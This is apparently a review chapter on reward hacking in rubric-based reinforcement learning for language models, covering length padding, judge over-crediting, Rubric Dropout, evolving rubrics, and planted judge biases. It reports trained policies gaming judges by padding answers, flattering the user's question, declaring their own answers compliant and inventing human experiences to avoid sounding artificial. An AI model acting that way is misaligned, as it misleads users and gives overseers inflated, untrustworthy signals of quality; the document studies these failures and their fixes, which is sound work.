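*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares additive and implicit aggregation after 200 updates on a medical model of similar size, with 31 billion parameters. Final answers were about twice as long with the additive reward. The model trained with that reward had a higher raw HealthBench Hard score than the one trained with the implicit reward (56.2 versus 50.5), but a much lower score after length adjustment (3.8 versus 31.9). A model of this size can evidently still gain much of its rubric score through length.

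### An accurate judge and a worse answer

The medical run with the strong judge is the important one for testing whether the rubric itself is at fault, because judge error is small there. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the final policy with the base model on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it.

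On 304 of the 432 prompts left after excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained policy when judging with the rubric but the base model when judging without it. It preferred the trained policy both with and without the rubric on only 69. Without the rubric, all three models on the panel usually preferred the base model: GPT-5.4 on 73.0% of prompts, Gemini 3 Pro on 72.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 68.0%.

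In the comparison without the rubric, the judges also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows the three judges' average scores, with changes as published.

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
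| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Conciseness changed by far the most. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The longer answers covered more of what the question called for, but the judges didn't think the added coverage justified the length.

Overall quality fell much less when the training judge was stronger. It dropped by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in science with the strong judge, where the drop was smallest, the trained policy won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons.

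The effect was also much milder on HealthBench prompts. There the same medical policy wrote 1.7 times as much as the base model, its overall score fell by 0.24, and the panel preferred the base model on 57% of prompts, excluding ties. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the rubrics can't explain the rubric-free scores, because those judges saw no rubric and the policy was trained on RubricHub in both cases. The smaller increase in length seems a more likely reason.

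Length also accounts for most of the policy's apparent progress on HealthBench. The policy's raw score rose from 21.2 to 30.8 as its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. OpenAI's length correction would change those scores to 20.8 and 22.2, cutting the gain from 9.6 points to 1.4. Even if the correction fits this policy only roughly, the raw gain is poor evidence that patients would get better answers.

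### What the criteria pay for

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics specify in detail what a response should include but cover little of what it should avoid. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts by what the judge has to check. Criteria for the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, criteria for the absence of something carried 8.6%, and unclassified criteria carried the rest.

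| What the criterion checks | Share of weight (%) | Met by base model (%) | Met by trained policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Lists items, such as symptoms | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| States a specific fact | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Follows a style or format | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| All presence-based | 90.2 | 27.6 | 42.5 |
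| Claims are correct | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Avoids something undesirable | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| All absence-based | 8.6 | 51.6 | 49.6 |

The total score rose by 13.5 points, about 13.4 of them from presence-based criteria. The small decline on absence-based criteria lowered the score by less than 0.2 points. If the policy had failed all the absence-based criteria, it would have lost about 4.4 points, a third of what it gained by including more. The reward therefore gives a policy little incentive to leave anything out.

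Scores rose most on disclaimers, which are also the easiest items to add because advice to consult a doctor fits almost any medical prompt. Gains were smaller on criteria that require the policy to know and state a specific fact. These criteria carry about half of the weight, so the policy didn't earn its reward from boilerplate alone. Style criteria improved by less than six points. They cover plain language as well as formatting, and the study didn't count the policy's headings or lists, so it provides little evidence about format exploitation.

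*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced OnlineRubrics, had already described the problem. In its example, a rubric on testing for carbon dioxide requires only a mention that limewater turns milky, so an answer that needlessly adds how the resulting compound dissolves in acid still gets full marks.

The policy also has to answer without seeing the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria into the base model's prompt, its medical reward from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75, higher than any policy reached through training. Some of that increase is trivial, because many criteria state the fact they ask for. Still, without the rubric, a policy is more likely to meet the criteria if it covers everything they might plausibly include, which naturally makes its answers longer.

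### Length, claims and errors

To relate length to the reward, Mahmoud and colleagues followed 500 prompts through eight checkpoints and extracted the factual claims from the answers to 200 of them. They subtracted each prompt's average across the checkpoints from its measurements, so the correlations describe how answers to the same prompt changed over training. Otherwise, hard prompts would distort the result, because they have both low rubric scores and many errors.

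| Correlation with | Presence-based criteria met | Absence-based criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.53 | about 0 |
| Number of claims | 0.44 | about 0 |
| Number of incorrect claims | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are incorrect | −0.01 | −0.12 |

Answers that met more presence-based criteria were longer and contained more false statements, but the share of false statements was no higher. The lower score for factual correctness may therefore reflect longer answers rather than a less accurate policy, because the judges' scale counts errors. One or two false claims earn a 5, three or four earn a 3, and five or more earn a 1. If a tenth of the claims are false, an answer with 20 claims would get a 5 and one with 50 would get a 1. The lower score is still fair, since a patient who reads five false claims is worse off than one who reads two.

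The correlations are weaker evidence of a mechanism than they look. Length and presence-based scores both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise over the same eight checkpoints will correlate, even if neither affects the other. Subtracting each prompt's average doesn't remove this shared trend. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the analysis is correlational, and name reweighting the criteria and adding negative ones as the experiments that would test the mechanism. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a rival explanation, that the damage comes more from adding up the criteria separately than from what they leave out.

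### Would a taste for length change the verdict?

The case against the trained policy depends on three language models as judges, and language models often favour long answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers, reports 419 cases in which GPT-4o disagreed with people. In 248 of them, GPT-4o chose the longer answer and people preferred the concise one. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. The ratio in the medical run was the same, by chance. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini 2.5 models preferred the longer answer, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one.

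The panel used newer models, which may be less biased towards length. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found almost no correlation between length and verdict in 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, though only with one set of judging instructions. Any remaining bias towards length would have helped the trained policy, which still lost.

The judges' instructions weaken that argument because they already favor shorter answers. Conciseness is one of the five qualities to score. The relevance scale penalizes padding, and the factual correctness scale counts errors, which tend to accumulate in long answers. The instructions also rank a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The average of the four scores other than conciseness falls by only 0.26 points. The overall score is a separate judgment, but the judge gives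 it just after writing a paragraph about padding, so padding probably affects it too.

The wording of the instructions can matter a great deal. Ryu and colleagues used the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues to compare their own policies, then repeated some of the comparisons with different instructions. One policy, whose answers were about 2.8 times as long as the base model's, won 20.7% of comparisons under the original instructions and 88.6% under the alternative. The repeat did not include a policy trained with the ordinary rubric reward, so the 78.4% preference for the base model could be much smaller with other wording, or might even reverse. The lower score for conciseness would be harder to attribute to wording, since the answers had become nearly three times as long.

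Each setting also had only one training run, so chance could have affected the exact figures. Later work found the same reversal in medicine. With the same base model, prompts and judging instructions, Ryu and colleagues' standard rubric policy won 3.1% of comparisons. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found the reversal using a different policy, three runs and two other judges, which preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of medical comparisons. But in science, one of those judges preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. The medical result therefore looks solid, while the result of judging science answers without a rubric may depend mostly on which model is the judge.

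Training on the same prompts with a Bradley-Terry reward model or a holistic judge might have made answers even longer, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, learned reward models made answers 1.3 to 2.3 times as long. Answers from Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric policies trained with a strong judge became 1.6 and 2.8 times as long, but those policies started from a different model, used different prompts and had more room to grow.

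## Longer training and larger models: Rubric Dropout and rubrics revised during training

Under the weak training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy declined slightly late in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked this kind of decline over longer training and in three sizes of policy, and tested a small change to the reward that slows it.

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and scientific prompts, using GRPO and GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 updates, the policy answered prompts from two benchmarks outside the training data: 1,000 from HealthBench Hard and 368 from ResearchQA, a collection of scholarly questions. The training judge and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both marked the answers against the benchmarks' own rubrics. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per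 token as GPT-4o-mini, which makes it too expensive to mark every answer during training.

For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near update 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 points to as much as 44. In science, the reference score peaked at 67.5% near update 200 and had dropped 21.5 points by update 600.

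A reference judge that was always too strict would lower the whole curve without making it turn downwards. A judge that became stricter as the answers changed could cause the downturn, and Yang and colleagues accept that the curves alone can't rule this out. However, Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar but smaller decline with the same training judge when a panel of three other models scored the answers.

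Yang and colleagues' two judges both score against a rubric, so the curves mainly show how far the policy exploited the training judge's mistakes. They therefore do not capture the harm that Mahmoud and colleagues found with rubric-free judging. The fall in medicine is more striking because extra length usually raises a HealthBench score.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each update, always keeping at least three. The name comes from a technique for neural networks that switches off random units during training, so that the network can't depend on any one of them. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no judging costs, and evaluation always uses the full list. If $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for a hidden one, the reward becomes

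$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}.$$

In an invented example, someone who takes blood-pressure tablets asks whether ibuprofen is safe. Answer A follows a tidy template, and answer B is a plain paragraph with more medical substance. Each training update leaves out three of the six rubric criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | First update | Second update |
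|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 8 | not met | met | kept | hidden |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 6 | met | met | hidden | hidden |
| Mentions the risk to the kidneys | 5 | not met | met | kept | kept |
| Puts the answer under clear headings | 5 | met | not met | hidden | kept |
| Ends with a summary | 4 | met | not met | kept | hidden |
| Advises checking with a pharmacist | 6 | met | not met | hidden | kept |

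On the full rubric, A scores 0.62 and B 0.56, so training would favour the template every time this pair came up. With dropout, B scores higher in the first update, 0.76 to 0.24, and A scores higher in the second, 0.69 to 0.31. Of the 20 ways to keep three of the six criteria, A scores higher under 11, B under eight, and they tie under one.

All answers to a prompt share the same selection within an update. If A were scored on the first selection and B on the second, their scores would be 0.24 and 0.31, and the difference would reflect the selections as much as the answers.

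The template still wins slightly more often than it loses, and this holds more generally. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout leaves an answer's average lead over its group unchanged except for a factor of $1-f$, where $f$ is the hidden share. What it adds is noise, with variance

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\, \delta_k^2,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the difference between this answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average verdict. Suppose half the criteria are hidden and an answer leads by six points because it alone meets one heavy criterion. Its lead then averages three points, with a standard deviation of about three. A lead of six points built from three criteria worth two points each also averages three, but with a standard deviation of only 1.7. A shortcut that satisfies a single criterion therefore gets a less steady signal than a broad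 improvement. Yang and colleagues call this a motivating intuition and not an established mechanism. It gives no reason to expect dropout to remove the incentive to take shortcuts.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken Rubric Dropout, because when one criterion is hidden, a similar one can still reward the same behaviour. One RubricHub prompt asks at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation of the joint. One sentence would answer it, but the rubric has 16 criteria. Three concern the upper age limit, and one of those requires a separate section with that title. Another requires that two synonyms for the condition each appear at least twice, and another requires a numbered list of anatomical factors. Only two of the 16 call for a brief, focused answer.

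Hiding eight of these criteria at random would remove all three about the upper age limit only one time in ten. Block Dropout, the second version of the method, hides similar criteria together, so all three disappear about half the time. Before training, a text-embedding model measures how similar the criteria are in meaning, and the method groups those whose similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. It splits very large groups back into single criteria, because their criteria tend to share only a broad topic.

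### Slower decline, by model size

The table gives the reference judge's scores in per cent. The last three columns are averages over updates 400 to 600.

| Policy | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% hidden | Late, 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
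| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other, but it did not stop the decline. In science at 8 billion parameters, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak to update 600 with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points for the ordinary policy. Dropout hardly changed the peak scores. A developer who could use the reference judge would do better to stop training near update 200, where the ordinary policy scored ten points above the dropout policy's late average.

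Six hundred updates cover the training prompts about 1.3 times. When Yang and colleagues extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two full passes over the prompts, the dropout policies kept their lead in both subjects. This makes it less likely that dropout only delays the same collapse by a few hundred updates, although two passes is still a short run.

The gains in medicine are less certain than they appear in the table. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria hidden. One run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, which is about the same as without dropout. Almost every other setting has only one run, so a gain of one or two points could easily be chance. The gains of six and seven points in science at 8 billion parameters are less likely to be chance.

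The same caution applies to Block Dropout, which beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six published comparisons. The largest difference, again for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, comes from comparing one block run with the weaker of two ordinary runs. Averaging both runs of each kind reduces it to less than one point. In medicine, hiding between 20% and 50% of the criteria helped at least a little, but hiding 60% scored slightly lower than hiding none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left to describe a good answer.

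### Over-credited criteria and template answers

At update 600, both judges marked every positively weighted criterion separately. For the ordinary 8-billion-parameter medical policy, the training judge accepted 87.7% of criteria and the reference judge 48.7%. Over-crediting, where the training judge accepted a criterion that the reference judge rejected, occurred for 41.5% of criteria, and the reverse occurred for 2.5%. When half the criteria were hidden during training, the training judge accepted almost the same share, but the reference judge's share rose to 52.3%. In science, the reference judge's share rose from 46.0% to 53.4%.

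Yang and colleagues break down the reference judge's pass rates by type of criterion, but they don't do the same for over-crediting. Since the training judge accepted nearly nine in ten criteria, a low pass rate from the reference judge still gives some indication of where the training judge gave undeserved credit.

| Type of criterion (8B policies) | Passed, no dropout (%) | Passed, 50% hidden (%) |
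|---|---|---|
| Medicine: awareness of the user's context | 31.3 | 44.0 |
| Medicine: communication | 35.4 | 35.9 |
| Science: comparisons | 41.9 | 55.9 |
| Science: limitations | 52.4 | 64.8 |
| Science: examples | 59.5 | 63.4 |
| Science: citations | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Dropout helped most with criteria that require the policy to adapt to a particular user or to analyse a question. It helped little with communication criteria and not at all with citation criteria, which the policies almost never met according to the reference judge.

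Late in training, the ordinary policies' answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which meet structural criteria but contain little information. In science, every late answer from the ordinary 8-billion-parameter policy reached the length limit. Some of the drop in its reference score may therefore come from answers being cut off before they reached a promised point. The paper doesn't report average lengths or whether the dropout policies also hit the limit, so it can't show that dropout shortens answers.

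It does report entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next words. Late in the science runs, entropy was 0.295 without dropout, 0.347 with it and 0.356 with Block Dropout. The medicine runs had the same order, with smaller differences. The dropout policies had evidently converged less on a single template, but varied wording can still be padding.

### From three small models to frontier models

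At first sight, larger policies exploit the judge less. Without dropout, over-crediting late in training averaged 57.6% in medicine for the smallest policy, 47.1% for the middle one and 40.4% for the largest. In science, the figures were 48.3%, 46.7% and 37.3%.

Most of this difference probably arises because larger models meet more criteria, which leaves fewer to credit by mistake. A fairer comparison uses the share of criteria rejected by the reference judge that the training judge accepted. At update 600, this share in medicine was 83% for the 4-billion-parameter policy and 81% for the 8-billion-parameter one. In science, it was 87% and 80%. By this measure, doubling the size of the policy made little difference in medicine and a modest one in science. The fall from peak to late average in science shows no steady trend with model size either, at 16, 22 and 17 points from the smallest model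 to the largest.

Mahmoud and colleagues, who tested policies from 7 to 32 billion parameters, also found that exploitation rose by a similar amount at every size. Together the two studies make it unlikely that size alone prevents exploitation, but their results can't be used to predict how much a frontier model would exploit a rubric. All these policies come from the Qwen family, and neither study compares how answer length grows at different sizes. A frontier model might earn more of its rubric credit legitimately and so gain less from exploitation. But its developers would have more trouble detecting any exploitation, because they may not have a reference judge that is clearly stronger than the policy, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 is clearly stronger than an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

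### New criteria from the policy's own answers

Dropout doesn't change the wording of the rubric, so it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. Rezaei and colleagues' OnlineRubrics adds criteria during training. At each update, the current policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a control model, either the model from before training or the policy from the previous step, writes eight more. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs and lists differences that the existing rubric misses. It is instructed to look for answers that follow the letter of the rubric but not its spirit. It then turns the differences into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight to add to the human-written rubric for that update.

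Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound on the error in the training signal. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some in the rubric and some missing from it. If $g_U$ is the update direction under true quality and $g_R$ the direction under the rubric, then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria, and the square root depends on how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. The argument assumes, however, that each new criterion belongs to true quality. One that merely invites more text could make the signal worse.

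Some of the new criteria discourage padding, but others reward additional content. One rewards responses that avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", and about 8% of the new criteria that Rezaei and colleagues sorted by theme concern gaming of this kind. But in an example about a chemical synthesis, only one of the 13 new criteria rewards a concise answer, and it accounts for 3 of the 43 added points. Others reward including reaction yields, purification steps, an economic analysis, an alternative route and advice on scaling up.

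Rezaei and colleagues report no answer lengths. Their AlpacaEval results, for policies that all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, give an indirect indication.

| Training reward | Win rate, raw (%) | Win rate, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Holistic judge | 42.2 | 26.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human-written rubric and universal criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 |
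| OnlineRubrics, starting model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 55.0 | 30.4 |

With the previous policy as control, OnlineRubrics gained 25 points in raw win rate but only 2.2 after length correction. The 30.4% looked like a fall in Jiang and colleagues' comparison only because their starting model had a higher score. Still, the two OnlineRubrics policies have the widest gaps between raw and corrected rates, which suggests that their answers lengthened the most. The FORK experiments later measured this directly.

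The universal criteria in the fourth row come from the checklist study by Viswanathan and colleagues, which did not test their effect separately. Here they lowered the raw rate by 2.0 points and raised the corrected rate by 2.3, as one would expect if they discouraged padding. After correction, adding these fixed criteria worked about as well as OnlineRubrics with the previous policy as control, without needing a model to write criteria during training.

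### Evolving rubrics for research reports

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a report with citations. A language model first writes criteria from search results, which stay in place throughout training. At each update, GPT-4.1 reads all eight answers to a prompt, along with the sources the agent found, and proposes up to five more criteria. Each one either rewards a strength or newly discovered fact, or penalises a fault. The system then discards any added criterion on which all eight answers score the same and keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those whose scores vary most.

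Shao and colleagues say that negative criteria can suppress one exploit, copying retrieved text word for word to improve the citation score, but they don't measure this. They do test criteria against another exploit in a small trial with a single prompt, which asked for a survey of research on retrieval-augmented generation (having a model look up documents before it answers). The initial rubric had one criterion, that the answer mention the first paper on the subject, so it didn't discourage the irrelevant Python code that some answers contained. With evolving rubrics, GPT-4.1 detected the code and wrote criteria against it, and the code became less common than in the run with the fixed rubric. Because a rubric with one criterion is easy to improve on, the trial shows that the mechanism can work but not how often it would help with a normal rubric.

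In the full-scale comparison, evolving rubrics beat the fixed search-based ones by up to two points on average over three benchmarks, and the gap widened during training. Shao and colleagues stopped the final run after 4,000 updates, or more than 14 passes through the prompts, because performance had levelled off, not because it had collapsed. This is encouraging for long training, but evolving rubrics may not be the reason, because the fixed-rubric run was at most two points behind and so apparently didn't collapse either. The setup also differed from Yang and colleagues' in its search tools and its training judge, GPT-4.1-mini. All the main benchmarks use rubrics to score answers.

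Some exploitation of the judge may have remained. A policy that skipped the initial supervised training earned the highest reward during reinforcement learning but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that it had adapted to the training judge's particular preferences.

Yang and colleagues' results also raise a question about keeping the criteria with the most varied scores. They tested POW3R, which gives such criteria more weight. Late in training, its reference score in medicine was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary reward, and over-crediting was slightly higher. A criterion that separates the current answers is informative, but it may also be the one the policy is just learning to game. The difference is small for a single run, and they used a simplified version of POW3R. DR Tulu can also add a negative criterion once a trick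 appears, which POW3R cannot do.

DR Tulu's total output, including text returned by its search tools, shrank early in training, grew slowly and then shrank again after thousands of updates. On one science benchmark, its finished reports were less than a third as long as those of OpenAI's Deep Research, but 1.4 times as long as those of Gemini 3 Pro with search. Shao and colleagues don't compare report lengths before and after reinforcement learning, or between fixed and evolving rubrics, so we don't know how the new criteria affected length.

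## Flattery, self-praise and formatting under rubric rewards

A policy can also raise its score through tone and form, by complimenting the user's question, declaring its own answer complete, or using a layout that the judge scores higher. Rubrics rarely ask for compliments or self-praise, so the gain must usually come from the judge's mistakes. The training judges that Mahmoud and colleagues studied credited criteria that stronger judges rejected, and a judge may do this because an answer sounds assured or claims to have met the criterion. Research teams at Ant Group and Meta encountered this problem in 2025 and changed their rewards to stop it. A later study planted such preferences in a judge to see when a policy would find them.

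### Praise for the question

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction following, creative writing and emotional conversation. Many of their rubrics rate broad qualities on a scale, such as how well an answer connects with the user, instead of checking for specific content. In the first runs, which focused on a few abilities, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria without improving. The researchers examined answers with abnormally high rewards, classified the recurring tricks, and wrote a filter to detect two of them: opening praise for the user's question and praise for the answer itself.

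The filter is a set of instructions for a language model. It checks the first sentence for a compliment to the question, so "This is a great question" counts and "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't. It then searches the whole text for favourable remarks about the answer, including ones in a closing note or under a bold label. An answer with either feature gets a reward of zero, whatever its other merits. With $v$ equal to 1 for a flagged answer and 0 otherwise, and a plain weighted sum of the ratings $r_k$, the reward is

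$$R = (1 - v)\sum_k w_k\, r_k.$$

This veto covers only a narrow kind of flattery. Under the written instructions, "You have clearly thought hard about this" would probably pass because it compliments the user, not the question. An answer whose third paragraph agrees with a user's mistaken belief would probably pass too, though it can do more harm than an opening compliment.

Huang and colleagues report that training was steadier and could continue for longer with the filter, because the sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless became less of a problem. They give no measurements of this effect and don't say how often the policy flattered users before or after the filter was added. The finished model's average score on seven writing, emotional-intelligence and instruction benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5, but the filter was one of many parts of the training, so the gain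 can't be credited to it.

Huang and colleagues also wrote rubrics for tone. One, for a plain narrative style, rewards short sentences and restrained emotion and treats any sign of artificiality as a serious failure. In one example, a user asks, "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The starting model replied that it has no such experiences. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with the line "My body was a symphony of ache". Huang and colleagues present this as more human and less formulaic, but the story is untrue and the style isn't plain. The rubric has no criterion for truth, so a policy can satisfy it by inventing experiences. This is only one example, but penalizing responses for sounding artificial may well teach a policy to pretend to be human.

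### Answers that certify themselves

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The reward was 1 if the judge marked every criterion as met and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the policy began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave those answers undeserved credit.

One prompt was a request for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. After each joke, the policy added a note in brackets about the requirements the joke met. It also added a paragraph confirming that all the jokes complied, then revised one joke and repeatedly reprinted the set. Self-praise can therefore make answers longer too, and researchers who measured only length would record it as padding.

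He and colleagues responded by adding two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean answer without oddities such as "very verbose self-evaluation", and the other requires a complete last sentence. These resemble the universal criterion against excess content in the checklist study, but here a single failure removes the whole reward. They also trained the judge on verdicts by human experts. Its agreement with the experts, measured by the F1 score (which accounts for both missed and mistaken credits, with 1 being perfect), rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723.

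They write that the extra criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but the published evidence is one pair of sample answers for each safeguard. With the criteria, the policy gave the teacher five jokes and stopped. For the trained judge, the sample prompt asked for an invitation to a dragon-themed party with no more than five exclamation marks. Under the untrained judge, the policy counted its exclamation marks and rewrote the invitation several times. Under the trained judge, it wrote a single version with ten exclamation marks, so better judging evidently removed the commentary in this case but did not get the policy to keep to the limit.

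### Why a veto works better than one more criterion

The form of the reward matters as much as the wording of the safeguard. In a hypothetical example, a rubric has seven equally weighted criteria and an answer meets five. A closing sentence claiming that the answer meets all seven leads the judge to credit the other two. The table compares the answer's reward with and without that sentence, assuming the judge reliably notices self-praise when a criterion or filter tells it to look.

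| Reward | Without the claim | With the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, no safeguard | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Additive, with the two extra criteria | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Additive, with a veto on self-praise | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| All-or-nothing, no safeguard | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| All-or-nothing, with the two extra criteria | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With an additive reward, the extra criteria reduce the advantage of self-praise but don't remove it, because self-praise earns credit on two criteria and loses it on only one. A developer who copied the two criteria from He and colleagues into an ordinary additive rubric could therefore get much less protection than they report.

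### Planting a preference in the judge

Both teams found the problem in runs where the judge's biases were unknown, so neither could say when exploitation began or which bias had caused it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces a test environment called CHERRL that makes both known. One judge scores the answer against the rubric. A second judge checks only whether the answer shows a chosen habit, and returns $b = 1$ if it does and $b = 0$ if not. The policy trains on

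$$R_{\text{biased}} = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b,$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the main runs. An answer with a clean score of 0.4 and the habit earns 0.9, more than one with a clean score of 0.8 and no habit. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see whether a rising reward comes from the rubric or the bonus.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers planted four preferences in turn. The lexical judge favoured particular wording, such as "empower" in one dataset and a closing "feel free" in the other. The tone judge favoured blessings and warm closing phrases, the self-praise judge favoured answers that commend themselves, and the format judge favoured a fixed three-part layout. The researchers tested each preference on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of prompts with explicit constraints, for a total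 of eight settings with one run each.

They dated the start of exploitation to the first update at which the share of answers earning the bonus and the share of highest-scoring answers showing the habit both reached set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, from 16% to 24% for the first share and 15% to 30% for the second, and chose the update that came up most often.

| Dataset | Planted preference | Start of exploitation (update) | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio |
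|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Format | never | – | – |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | never | – | – |

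The policy exploited six of the eight preferences. In those runs, the biased reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The clean score also comes from a language model judge, but when two of the paper's authors scored answers from 24 points in training by hand, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, which is small compared with a bonus of 0.5.

A run of 400 updates would not have shown self-praise on either dataset, and the training runs in the checklist study and *Rubrics as Rewards* were both shorter than that. Update counts aren't directly comparable across models and batch sizes, but the absence of a behavior early in training is weak evidence that it will never appear.

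### Habits that accompany good answers

The odds ratio in the table measures whether a habit tends to appear in good answers or poor ones before exploitation begins. The researchers count an answer as good if its clean score is above 0.5, and use only the first 60 updates. If $p_{\text{good}}$ is the share of good answers that show the habit and $p_{\text{poor}}$ the share of poor ones, then

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_{\text{good}}/(1-p_{\text{good}})}{p_{\text{poor}}/(1-p_{\text{poor}})}.$$

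A value of 1 means the habit is equally common in both groups, and a lower value means it is more common in poor answers. The figures for an invented sample of 1,000 answers might look like this.

| Habit | Among 400 good answers | Among 600 poor answers | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing phrase | 40 | 60 | (40/360) ÷ (60/540) = 1.00 |
| Self-praise | 4 | 11 | (4/396) ÷ (11/589) = 0.54 |

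On each dataset, the policy exploited habits with higher odds ratios sooner. The proposed explanation is that an update which reinforces a good answer reinforces everything in it. A warm closing often appears in good answers, so it spreads with them, and the policy soon receives the bonus regularly. Self-praise appears more often in poor answers, so ordinary progress on the task makes it rarer, and the policy takes longer to learn to exploit it.

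Even if the odds ratio were unrelated to the order, it would match perfectly on both datasets one time in 36 by chance, so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. The explanation also doesn't fit the size of the effect well. Suppose good answers in the invented sample have a clean score of 0.7 and poor ones 0.3. Answers with the warm closing then average 0.46, the same as those without it, and the bonus puts them 0.50 ahead. Answers with self-praise average 0.41, and the bonus still puts them about 0.45 ahead of the rest. The difference between those leads, about 0.05, seems far too small to delay exploitation by nearly 400 updates.

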